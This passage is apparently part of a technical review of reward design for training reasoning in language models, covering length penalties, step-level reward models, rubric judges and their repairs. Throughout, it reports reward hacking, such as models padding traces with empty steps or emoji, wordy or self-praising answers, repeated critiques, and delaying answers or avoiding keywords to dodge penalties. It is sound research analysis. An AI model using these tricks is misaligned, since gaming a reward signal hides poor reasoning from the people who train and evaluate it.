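With $d$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 0.001, that is 1,000 tokens. Beyond this point, a longer trace loses reward unless it makes the answer more likely to be correct.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not write longer responses when PPO rewarded only its answers to MATH problems. With the length term it did, and it also began to check its work and go back over mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses without the length term on mathematics but not on programming, so the KL penalty doesn't always prevent longer reasoning. The decay $\kappa$ may also explain why Llama's responses didn't get longer. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.95, the default, and DeepSeek-AI found PPO much weaker than GRPO at that value. A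 higher value might have helped Llama without the length term.

It is also unclear how much the length term helped accuracy. Ye and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 918 older AIME problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On MATH it rose from 81.6% to 83.2%. They compare these scores only with the model's scores before this training, so answer-only PPO might have done as well. In many cases, models also learned to get the length reward by repeating themselves.

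Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, penalized repetition directly. They wanted their models to try many approaches, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt at a high temperature and added a bonus for less predictable tokens. Their reward overrides the answer score when a response has an obvious defect:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the response is repetitive, too long or garbled}\\ r_{\text{answer}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

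The program looks for repeated word sequences, mixed languages and corrupted characters, and it filters by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Hou and colleagues calculate a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from its own reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the other 63 responses are correct and pass these checks, a wrong answer that also passes them gets an advantage of −1, and a repetitive response gets −2 even if its answer is correct.

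They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this penalty and tested both versions on 500 MATH problems. After 40 steps, the two were about equally accurate. After 120 steps, the version with the penalty had 81.2% accuracy and exceeded the maximum length in 1.6% of its responses, while the version without it had 76.4% accuracy and exceeded the maximum in 16.3%. This is good evidence that a form term can keep training stable. However, the penalty stopped responses from growing out of control, whereas in reasoning collapse they shrink.

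The full training method also helped outside mathematics. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 42.3% to 48.3% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 49.5% to 56.1%, although the training data contained almost no science. Hou and colleagues used only MATH to test the effect of removing the penalty, so the penalty may have contributed little to the gains on GPQA.

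In the *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a gentler penalty for overlong text. When training the coding model Mellum 2, they lowered the reward gradually as a response approached the maximum length. They excluded responses that exceeded the maximum from the update, so the model wasn't penalized for reasoning that was cut off. They also trained without a KL penalty, and so without the pressure against long responses that worried Ye and colleagues.

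### Making responses cheaper

GRPO can favor certain lengths even without a length term, because its original formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two correct responses each have an advantage of 0.38, each token is reinforced with a weight of 0.00076 in a 500-token response and 0.00019 in a 2,000-token one. Likewise, each token of a wrong response is discouraged less when the response is long. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that GRPO therefore favors short correct responses and long wrong ones.

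Truncation, a simple length penalty described in *DLER* (2025), gives zero reward to any response over a limit. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied truncation and three alternatives in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but under truncation only correct answers within 4,000 tokens earned a reward.

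Training went through two stages with all four rewards. The model first adapted to the length limit, and its average response fell from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. After that, length barely changed, while accuracy kept changing or recovered. Stopping after the first stage could therefore lead an experimenter to overestimate how much a length penalty hurts accuracy.

The rewards also ranked differently depending on how many tokens the model could use at test time. The reward from Kimi 1.5 scores each response by its length relative to others in its group. With the weight Wu and colleagues used, the shortest correct response gets 1.2 and the longest correct response gets 0.8, while a long wrong answer can get as little as −0.2. This reward did best when the test allowed only 2,000 tokens, but accuracy stagnated or collapsed when the test allowed 32,000. This fits the earlier warning about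 penalizing wrong answers for their length, although the Kimi reward also favors shorter correct answers.

When Wu and colleagues used truncation and trained only on prompts that the model solved at most half the time, the traces became too short and accuracy fell on several benchmarks. Wu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to short outputs, so in this case a length limit caused a kind of overfitting. Training only on easier prompts was stable, and on hard competition problems it worked about as well as training on the full set.

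Rewarding only short correct answers explains the shift toward short responses better than their explanation, a length penalty on wrong answers, because truncation gives every wrong answer zero, whatever its length. If one response in a group of eight is correct and short enough, GRPO gives it a large positive advantage and each of the others a small negative one. The others include many long attempts, so the update makes short responses more likely whether or not brevity helped solve the problem.

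Further experiments support this explanation. When Wu and colleagues left all wrong answers out of the update, reward differed only between short and long correct answers, and the model's responses shrank abruptly after about 400 steps. Stopping generation at the target length of 4,000 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and length. It left successful responses roughly unchanged but cut the average unsuccessful response from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, so length was less strongly associated with failure.

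They then applied their preferred recipe, with easy prompts, 24 responses per prompt and a tight generation limit, to six Qwen3 models. The table shows four of them on AIME 2025, before and after training:

| Model | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
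| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

The savings are substantial, and average accuracy didn't fall for any of the six models. But the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell for three of them, including the two largest. This looks like sharpening, although a change of 3.3 points corresponds to only one problem. Wu and colleagues took the trained models from very different points in training, between step 100 and step 1,440. If they chose those points by AIME score, the results look somewhat better than they should.

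A length limit treats every token alike, even though the model may need some of them to find the answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty only for what comes after the first correct answer:

$$R=r_{\text{answer}}-\lambda\,\frac{T-T_{\text{first}}}{T}$$

$T_{\text{first}}$ is the number of tokens up to that answer. The penalty applies only if the final answer is correct, $\lambda$ is 1, and the full reward also includes a format term. In the problem of the twelve pens, suppose a 200-token response first gives 8 as the answer after 120 tokens and spends the rest checking it. The penalty is 0.4. There is no penalty if the response first gives 24 and corrects it to 8 at the very end, or if the model does all its checking before it writes 8. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by delaying the answer, without using fewer tokens.

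The method shortened responses but also lowered accuracy. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-8B's average response length over seven benchmarks fell from 8,295 tokens to 6,303, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8%. Some versions first trained the model to imitate short correct solutions. With that stage, Qwen3-32B's average response length fell by about 40% and its accuracy by about 2.6 points.

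The training problems were all mathematics, so the other benchmarks measure how far the shortening carried over. One version shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 30% on everyday reasoning questions and about 25% on GPQA, but only 11% to 12% on programming and long documents, where reinforcement learning without a length penalty scored better on a combined measure of accuracy and length. Wu and colleagues also trained only on mathematics and saw shorter programming responses. A preference for brevity can evidently spread to unfamiliar tasks, but this change in style doesn't show that the model reasons better on them.

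### Penalizing steps instead of tokens

Another approach is to reduce the number of steps. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, argue that it is easier to recognize an unnecessary step than an unnecessary token. They divide each trace into segments, sort the segments into groups by length, and compare the number in each group with other responses to the same prompt:

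$$P(y)=-\sum_k w_k\,\frac{n_k(y)-\operatorname{mean}(n_k)}{\operatorname{std}(n_k)},\qquad R=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha P(y)$$

$n_k(y)$ is the number of segments in length group $k$, $w_k$ is that group's weight, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the whole penalty. Suppose responses to a prompt contain 10 very short segments on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A response with 14 of them scores −2 for that group, before weighting.

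Although the method is meant to save tokens, it gives short segments the highest weights. Song and colleagues chose this because failed responses contained more segments than successful ones, and the difference was greatest for short segments. This correlation doesn't show that short segments cause failure, since hard problems may cause both many short attempts and wrong answers. But in an experiment with the weights reversed, responses quickly grew longer and accuracy later collapsed. With the original weights, training was steadier and the model gradually wrote longer segments but shorter responses.

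The penalty shortened responses only slightly, however. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, it reduced the average response from 3,643 tokens to 3,427 and accuracy from 64.9% to 64.6%. With a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, it shortened responses by only 1%. By contrast, one of the penalties on tokens lengthened GRPO's responses to 3,866 tokens and also lowered accuracy.

The structure of the responses suggests why. With REINFORCE, the model wrote about 27 segments per response without a penalty and 21 with the segment penalty. With two token-based penalties, it wrote about 52 and 142, most of them very short. The models trained with token-based penalties seem to have replaced sustained steps with many brief attempts.

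The segment penalty has weaknesses too. It applies to wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in the number of steps. By default, the program finds segment boundaries by looking for certain keywords, so a model could lower its segment count by avoiding those words.

### Making the trace readable

Format terms usually check whether a response has the expected parts. The tag reward in *DeepSeek-R1* encourages the model to separate its reasoning from its answer, so that people can find and study the reasoning. Formatting can also affect the answer reward, because a checker that looks for a boxed answer may miss one written elsewhere. But a format check can't show that the model reasoned. The Llama trace that consisted of "reasoning process here" would pass if it had the right tags.

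Language rewards address a different problem. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, which made it hard to follow. When training R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added the share of words in the target language directly to the reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

The language reward is a strong incentive. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer with half its trace in the wrong language earns 1.5, and a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the right language earns 1. In a separate experiment, the language reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower programming scores because people prefer readable traces.

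Models are especially likely to switch languages on hard problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 at four levels of difficulty. The model kept to the right language in English and Chinese but became inconsistent in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. A developer who checks only easy prompts could miss the problem.

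Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, went further and taught two models that normally reasoned in English to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French. The models first imitated translated traces. Reinforcement learning on translated mathematics problems followed, with the reward

$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+0.2\,r_{\text{language}}+0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{repetition}}$$

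A language-identification program scores the reasoning trace and the rest of the response separately, and the trace counts for 60% of the language score. The format score ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the reasoning is properly enclosed and comes before a boxed answer. The repetition score ranges from −1 to 0 and penalizes repeated phrases, overused tokens and repeated characters.

These weights make correctness matter most. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, while even a badly written correct answer earns at least 0.7. The training used Dr. GRPO, so the small weights had only a small effect even when every answer in a group was correct.

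Both models started with none of their reasoning in the target language. After imitation, the share was between 72.5% and 96.5%, and after reinforcement learning it was 100% in every case. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Language | 3B model: original | After imitation | After RL | 7B model: original | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
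| Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

In German and Italian, the final models matched or beat the originals. In Spanish and French, reinforcement learning recovered between 14% and 59% of the loss, and more than half in only one of the four cases. Gurgurov and colleagues say it recovered most of the loss in these two languages, but the table doesn't support this.

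Three of the benchmarks tested reading comprehension, general knowledge and regional knowledge, which were not part of the reinforcement learning. Average scores on these three rose between the imitation stage and the end of training for both models in all four languages. But on GPQA, every final model scored lower than the model it was trained from. The larger model lost between 13 and 18 points and ended just above the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly all of that loss came from the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning recovered a small part of it.

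These results don't isolate the effect of the language reward, because Gurgurov and colleagues used all four terms together. They also gave the final models a system prompt in the target language but tested the earlier versions without one. The prompt may account for some of the improvement, including some of the rise to 100%.

The narrowest penalties target particular words. JetBrains released Mellum 2 in a Thinking version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which is supposed to answer directly. During an early run, the Instruct model began filling its answers with unmarked reasoning, full of words such as "wait" and "actually". Kojic and colleagues responded by reducing the reward for correct answers in three steps as the number of these words rose. They did not apply the penalty to the Thinking model's reasoning.

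Near the end of training, the average mathematics response contained 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it, or 0.75 and 0.21 per 1,000 characters. These figures imply that responses also shrank from very roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, so the model did more than replace a few words with synonyms. Kojic and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the two runs, so it's unclear whether the missing text was useful reasoning.

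## How can the quality of reasoning be scored, and how do models game the score?

A program can count words or tags, but it can't check whether one step of an argument follows from the last, so researchers use other methods to score reasoning. Some train a process reward model to score each step. Others measure how much the reasoning trace raises the probability of the correct answer, or ask a language model to grade the trace against written criteria. All of these scores usually go up when reasoning improves, but a model can also raise them without reasoning any better.

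### Scoring each step

A process reward model reads the problem and the trace up to the end of a step, then estimates the probability that the step is correct. Training one takes many labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues had people label them, but software can also do it, less accurately. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 solutions to each problem. They cut each solution off after every step and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complete it eight times from that point. A step counted as correct if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer.

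That takes 80 completions for one ten-step solution. Once the process reward model is trained, scoring takes much less compute because the model only has to read each response.

The labels show whether the model can still solve the problem from that point, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error, and the model recovers from it in 20% of completions. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, so the step will usually be labeled correct. The labels also don't show whether a step was necessary. A sentence like "First, we should understand the problem" leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it gets the same label as a step that makes progress.

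### Padding the trace for reward

Gao and colleagues then used the step scores in PPO. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward for a response with $K$ steps was

$$R=5\,r_{\text{answer}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the score of step $k$. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training with the answer reward alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it got worse from there.

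For example, when asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without doing either, and the process reward model gave them 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps were just single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response's total reward was 146.42. A correct answer was worth only 5, so six empty steps at 0.95 each would earn more than solving the problem, as would 42 steps at 0.12 each.

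Standardizing the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five, so stopping after two would have made the method look slightly disappointing instead of broken. Gao and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicts whether the final answer is correct, but it made no difference. This isn't surprising when a checker already supplies the exact result.

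They proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$q_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(q_k-\eta,\,0)$$

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one loses reward. The other repair, delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's:

$$q_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases}q_k-q_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ q_k & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

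When these are added up, everything cancels except $q_1$, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes.

Suppose a correct solution to the problem of the twelve pens has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.95. A padded response has twenty empty steps, each scoring 0.95, and a wrong answer. With $\eta$ at 0.9, the total rewards are:

| Step reward | Correct solution | Padded response |
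|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7.75 | 19.00 |
| Clip | 4.95 | 0 |
| Delta | 5.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip, then delta | 5.00 | 0 |

Bounding the total doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad. PPO credits each step with the reward from that step onward, which under delta, without discounting, is the step's own score plus the answer reward. The last step gets no score, so PPO can credit an extra filler step with up to 0.95 more than finishing. If the scores are clipped first, no step can score above zero and this advantage disappears. That may be why combining clipping and delta did best in the experiment, with 31.4% against 30.7% for delta alone and 30.3% for clipping alone. However, training with delta alone was stable, so the remaining incentive can't have been very strong.

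The combination beat the answer reward alone by less than one percentage point, and it also did better on nearly every measure with five other Qwen models. The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead defines the step reward as the logarithm of the estimated probability. Because that logarithm is never positive, extra steps can't increase the total reward. Twenty steps at 0.95 total about −1.03, while three total about −0.15, which gives the model some incentive to write fewer steps. The textbook also describes PRIME, a later method by Cui and colleagues that derives step rewards from final-answer labels and the model's own responses, so individual steps don't need to be labelled. It warns that any process reward model that favours plausible steps over valid ones may teach a model to sound correct while becoming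 less reliable.

### Measuring how much the trace helps

A trace that helps should make the correct answer more probable. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, turned this idea into a reward called DRER (Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward). Let $\ell_{\text{with}}$ be the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens after the trace, and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ the same average when the model has to answer immediately. The reward is

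$$R=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\tanh(\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}})$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ covers correctness and format, $\lambda$ is 1, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the trace raises the probability of answering 8 from 0.3 to 0.9, the difference is 1.10 and the trace term is 0.80. If it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the term is only about 0.10. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 3 from the task reward and a wrong one earns −0.5, so the trace term can never make the wrong answer pay better.

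This method needs no labels beyond the stored answer and no separate scorer. The model only computes the probability of a known answer with and without the trace, which is much faster than generating text. The score resembles Yu and colleagues' causal importance, except that it uses the correct answer instead of the one the model gave.

The comparison with answering immediately affects training mainly through the tanh. For a given prompt, $\ell_{\text{without}}$ is the same for every response, so without the tanh, subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. If two traces end with the correct answer at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model would have given that answer with probability 0.3 without reasoning, they receive rewards of 0.47 and 0.80. If that probability without reasoning were 0.001, both would receive more than 0.9999. The reward therefore barely distinguishes a fair trace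 from a good one on the problems where reasoning helps most.

He and colleagues measured the score on an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On grade-school word problems, when reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, the log probability of the correct answer rose by 2.46 on average. When the model was right both with and without reasoning, the log probability fell by 0.47 on the word problems and by 4.76 on LogicTree, their own set of computer-generated logic puzzles. They describe these two changes as marginal gains, but their tables show losses. So a negative score is not a reliable sign of bad reasoning.

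After 400 training steps on LogicTree with DRER, the model's accuracy on new LogicTree puzzles rose from 13% to 60%. On the hardest puzzles, which take eight levels of deduction, it rose from zero to 31%. Most of that gain probably comes from practising this type of puzzle, so the fairer comparison is with a model trained the same way without DRER. That model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. DRER also cut the number of tokens by about 75% compared with ordinary training.

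Some of that saving may come from another part of the method. DRER multiplies a response's advantage by

$$g=\exp(-d/8)$$

where $d$ is the number of tokens by which the response falls outside the usual range for correct responses of similar difficulty. A response 40 tokens too long keeps less than 1% of its advantage. This weakens negative advantages as well as positive ones, so the model learns almost nothing from a long, rambling wrong answer. He and colleagues didn't test the length rule and the trace term separately.

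One LogicTree response printed in the paper gets both answers right, but its trace consists of six generic instructions, such as analyzing the logical structure and checking consistency, and contains no deductions about the puzzle. The paper doesn't identify the model that wrote it, but the response illustrates the weakness of the score, which rewards any text that makes the right answer more probable, whether or not it contains a valid argument.

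### Grading with a rubric

A language model can also judge the reasoning. The designer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For each response, the judge reads the problem and the trace and decides which criteria the trace meets, and a program combines the marks into a score. This works without labelled steps and, for some criteria, without a correct answer. But someone has to write or generate the rubric, and every response in training needs at least one call to the judge, which is often larger than the model being trained.

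*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or confident text. Training rewards an increase in $J$ equally whether it comes from $r_{\text{true}}$ or from $B$, and growth in $B$ is reward hacking. Averaging several of the judge's scores for the same response reduces the noise but not the bias.

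Most of the evidence on this concerns rubrics for whole responses, not for reasoning traces. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with a rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's responses had become more complete but also wordier and less accurate. Criteria that reward including a given statement carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, so adding statements raised the score a lot and padding lowered it little.

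A model's comments on its own work can also sway the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models earned marks by adding long self-evaluations.

### Choosing what to count

The choice of criteria also matters for traces. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. For each of seven measures of a trace, they asked whether a higher score would help on the training tasks and how easily a model could raise the score by changing only its style.

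They chose evidence coverage and directionality. In the table below, the tricks for gaming the backtracking and uncertainty scores are their examples, and the rest are illustrations.

| Measure | What the judge looks for | A cheap way to raise it | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | Share of the observed details that the trace connects to its explanation | Mention every detail with a weak link | Yes |
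| Directionality | An argument that runs from evidence to explanation | Open with "Given these observations" | Yes |
| Backtracking | Admitted errors and changes of course | Stage a mistake and correct it | No |
| Uncertainty markers | Words such as "probably" | Hedge everything | No |
| Branchiness | Different candidate explanations | Invent weak rivals | No |
| Differential elimination | Alternatives ruled out for a stated reason | Rule out absurd alternatives | No |
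| Prior invocation | Remarks about how common something is | Add "usually" to a claim | No |

The screening appears to rest on judgement, since no reported training run used a rejected measure as a reward. The chosen measures also have weaknesses. The directionality prompt gives the judge "Given these observations..." as a sign of good reasoning, but a model can easily copy that phrase. It classes assuming an explanation and testing it against the evidence as a logical flaw, although careful investigators do this all the time.

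The total reward is the unweighted average of correctness, coverage and directionality, each scored from 0 to 1. A wrong answer with a perfect trace therefore earns 0.67, twice as much as a correct answer whose trace scores 0 on the other two measures. Accuracy improved even though the reward can favor wrong answers in this way. Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks that weren't in the training data. Average accuracy was 7.4 points higher than with the original models and 2.7 points higher than with answer-only GRPO.

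Both trace terms seem to have been necessary. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 49.9% when only answers were rewarded, 50.3% with coverage added, 50.2% with directionality added, and 52.1% with both. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the terms complement each other. But trace terms make up two-thirds of the reward when both are used and only half when one is used, so the extra weight may explain part of the gain.

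The DeepSeek model's traces changed as intended. Coverage rose from 33% to 53% and directionality from 0.21 to 0.60, while answer-only training left directionality at 0.16. All five measures outside the reward also rose. Salimi and colleagues treat this as evidence of better reasoning, but the five measures are counts per trace, so a longer trace can score higher without being better. They had also rejected two of the five, backtracking and uncertainty, as easy to inflate. A different language model did the final scoring, but it used similar definitions, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is partly circular. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence because they were measured without a judge.

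### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges can go wrong in training in the same way as the models they grade. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to compare two responses and predict which one people prefer. Before giving its verdict, the judge lists the differences between the responses, turns the important ones into criteria, and applies each criterion. These steps are its reasoning trace, and the human preference serves as the correct answer.

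A much larger Qwen model wrote the reference reasons used to score the trace, and only the cases in which its verdict matched the human one were kept. During training, another language model compares the judge's claims with the $K$ reference reasons. Each claim may match at most one reason, and the trace score is the sum of the match scores divided by $K$. The full method multiplies this score by the answer reward, so a correct verdict whose claims match none of the reference reasons receives no reward.

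The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter judge performed with different rewards. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a judge picks the better response, and RM-Bench includes differences in style that can mislead the judge. "Unsupported" is the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached without evidence matching the reference.

| Reward | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported | Differences listed |
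|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Answer only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Trace score added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Multiplied, no budget | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Multiplied, with budget | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

When trained with only the answer reward, the judge earned about as much of that reward as it did with the full method, and its RewardBench score rose. Neither measure showed that its reasons were drifting steadily away from the reference, or that its share of unsupported verdicts had nearly doubled. The problem did show up on RM-Bench, where accuracy fell below its starting point.

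Adding the trace score to the answer reward stopped the drift but worked less well than multiplying the two. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum rewarding plausible comments even when the verdict that follows is wrong. The earlier example of the polished essay showed the same weakness in additive rewards.

The budget discourages padding by counting only the first $K$ claims, so claims beyond that limit can't raise the score. Suppose there are three reference reasons and the judge makes eight claims, of which the second, fifth and seventh match perfectly. The trace would score 1 without a budget, but only one-third with it, because only the second claim falls within the limit. When the researchers removed the budget, the judge listed 8.1 differences per comparison instead of 3.3. Accuracy fell by less than a point on both tests, so a developer who watched only accuracy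 could have missed the padding. The rule against matching one claim to several reasons prevents the judge from scoring well with a single vague claim that fits everything. Removing that rule raised the unsupported share to 9.4%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar padding in a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the score measured only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A score that also penalized unmatched points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its trace reward rose while its answer reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition.

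RightDiff's reference reasons come from a language model, so "right" means that the judge found a match with that model's account of why people preferred a response. A language model also wrote the reference reasons for a separate test, built from cases where human annotators agreed. On that test, the full method recovered 79.6% of the main reasons, compared with 54.1% after answer-only training.

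### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed scorer also becomes less reliable as training goes on, because the model's traces look less and less like the text the scorer was designed for, and the model has more time to learn the scorer's weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. With 30% to 50% of the criteria removed, scores from a stronger judge improved by up to 3% on medical questions and up to 7% on scientific ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Both methods apply to rubrics for scoring responses.

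Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, let the model write new criteria for its own traces as it learns. For each problem, the model produces several responses and then, with a different prompt, proposes criteria for judging them. A separate language model, which doesn't change during training, checks which traces meet each criterion. The criterion counts only if

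$$\operatorname{corr}(v,z)>0.2$$

where $v$ records which responses meet it and $z$ records which have correct answers. It must also separate the responses, so a criterion that every trace meets is useless.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and three correct responses and one wrong one meet a criterion. The correlation between meeting the criterion and being correct is 0.5, so the criterion counts. If two correct and two wrong responses meet it, the correlation is zero and the program discards it. The model earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test, which encourages it to write harder ones when the old ones stop distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones. Each response earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for meeting the criteria that passed.

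The test is fairly easy to pass by luck. In a group like the one above, a meaningless criterion that applies to four responses chosen at random passes 24% of the time. Correlation also doesn't show that a criterion describes good reasoning. If shorter responses to a problem happen to be correct more often, "is concise" will pass. When the responses are all correct or all wrong, the correlation is undefined, so this method can't restore the learning signal on problems the model always solves.

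Sheng and colleagues compared the full method with a version that didn't reward the model for writing useful criteria. In that version, the trace reward kept rising while the correlation between the criteria and correct answers stayed flat, which suggests the model was getting better at meeting criteria that gave it no new information. With the reward for useful criteria, the correlation rose and the trace reward became harder to earn. Final accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was also higher.

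The gains over answer-only training were modest. Accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 32.5% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. A 4-billion-parameter model did not improve on AIME 2024. Writing and checking the criteria also slowed training.

Sheng and colleagues also trained the model on the criteria alone, without the answer reward. The model still improved, whereas random trace scores eventually made it worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the criteria are reliable even without an answer reward. But the program had used the correct answers to decide which criteria counted, so the model was still learning from those answers indirectly.

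## Do reasoning rewards help on harder or unfamiliar tasks?

If rewarding the quality of reasoning prevents overfitting, it should help most on problems unlike those in training. Testing this requires two models that differ only in whether their reasoning was rewarded, and test problems that are harder than the training problems or of a different kind. The Netflix experiment did not include such a test. Yu and colleagues added scores to the reward, but accuracy stayed about the same even on the kinds of task they used for training.

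A few studies meet both conditions or come close. In most of them, rewarding the reasoning trace raised scores by one or two percentage points on unfamiliar tests and by more on familiar tasks.

### Longer and more crowded stories

The most tightly controlled experiment is in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a downloaded model was pretrained on, so the researchers trained their own from scratch. It has 107 million parameters, about a fifth as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B, and was trained only on computer-generated stories in which people give, sell, swap, lend, break and repair objects, mixed with facts about who is related to whom.

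The model answers four kinds of question about these stories. In a deductive task, it follows the events forward to work out, say, who has the red ball at the end. In an abductive task, the story leaves out an event or a starting fact, and the model works backward to find it. In an inductive task, it looks for a rule about family relations, and in an analogy task, it applies a relation between two people to another pair.

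A story can be hard because many events happen to the object in question (its depth, from 1 to 10) or because many other people and objects surround it (its complexity, from 1 to 6). Pretraining covered depths 1 to 4 at the two lowest levels of complexity, or 8 of the 60 combinations. Zhu and colleagues then used GRPO on 220,000 tasks from a wider range, with the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}\lambda P+(1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

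$P$ is 1 if the whole trace matches a reference trace and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.8, so a correct answer gets a reward of 1 with a matching trace and 0.2 without one. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives an answer-only reward, and setting it to 1 gives the multiplicative form.

They tried six values of $\lambda$ on two mixtures of training stories. With both mixtures, the model trained with the answer-only reward scored lower on abductive tasks than the pretrained model. A $\lambda$ of 0.2 was enough to fix this. Gains on deductive tasks were largest at 0.8, while gains on inductive and analogy tasks showed no clear trend above 0.2.

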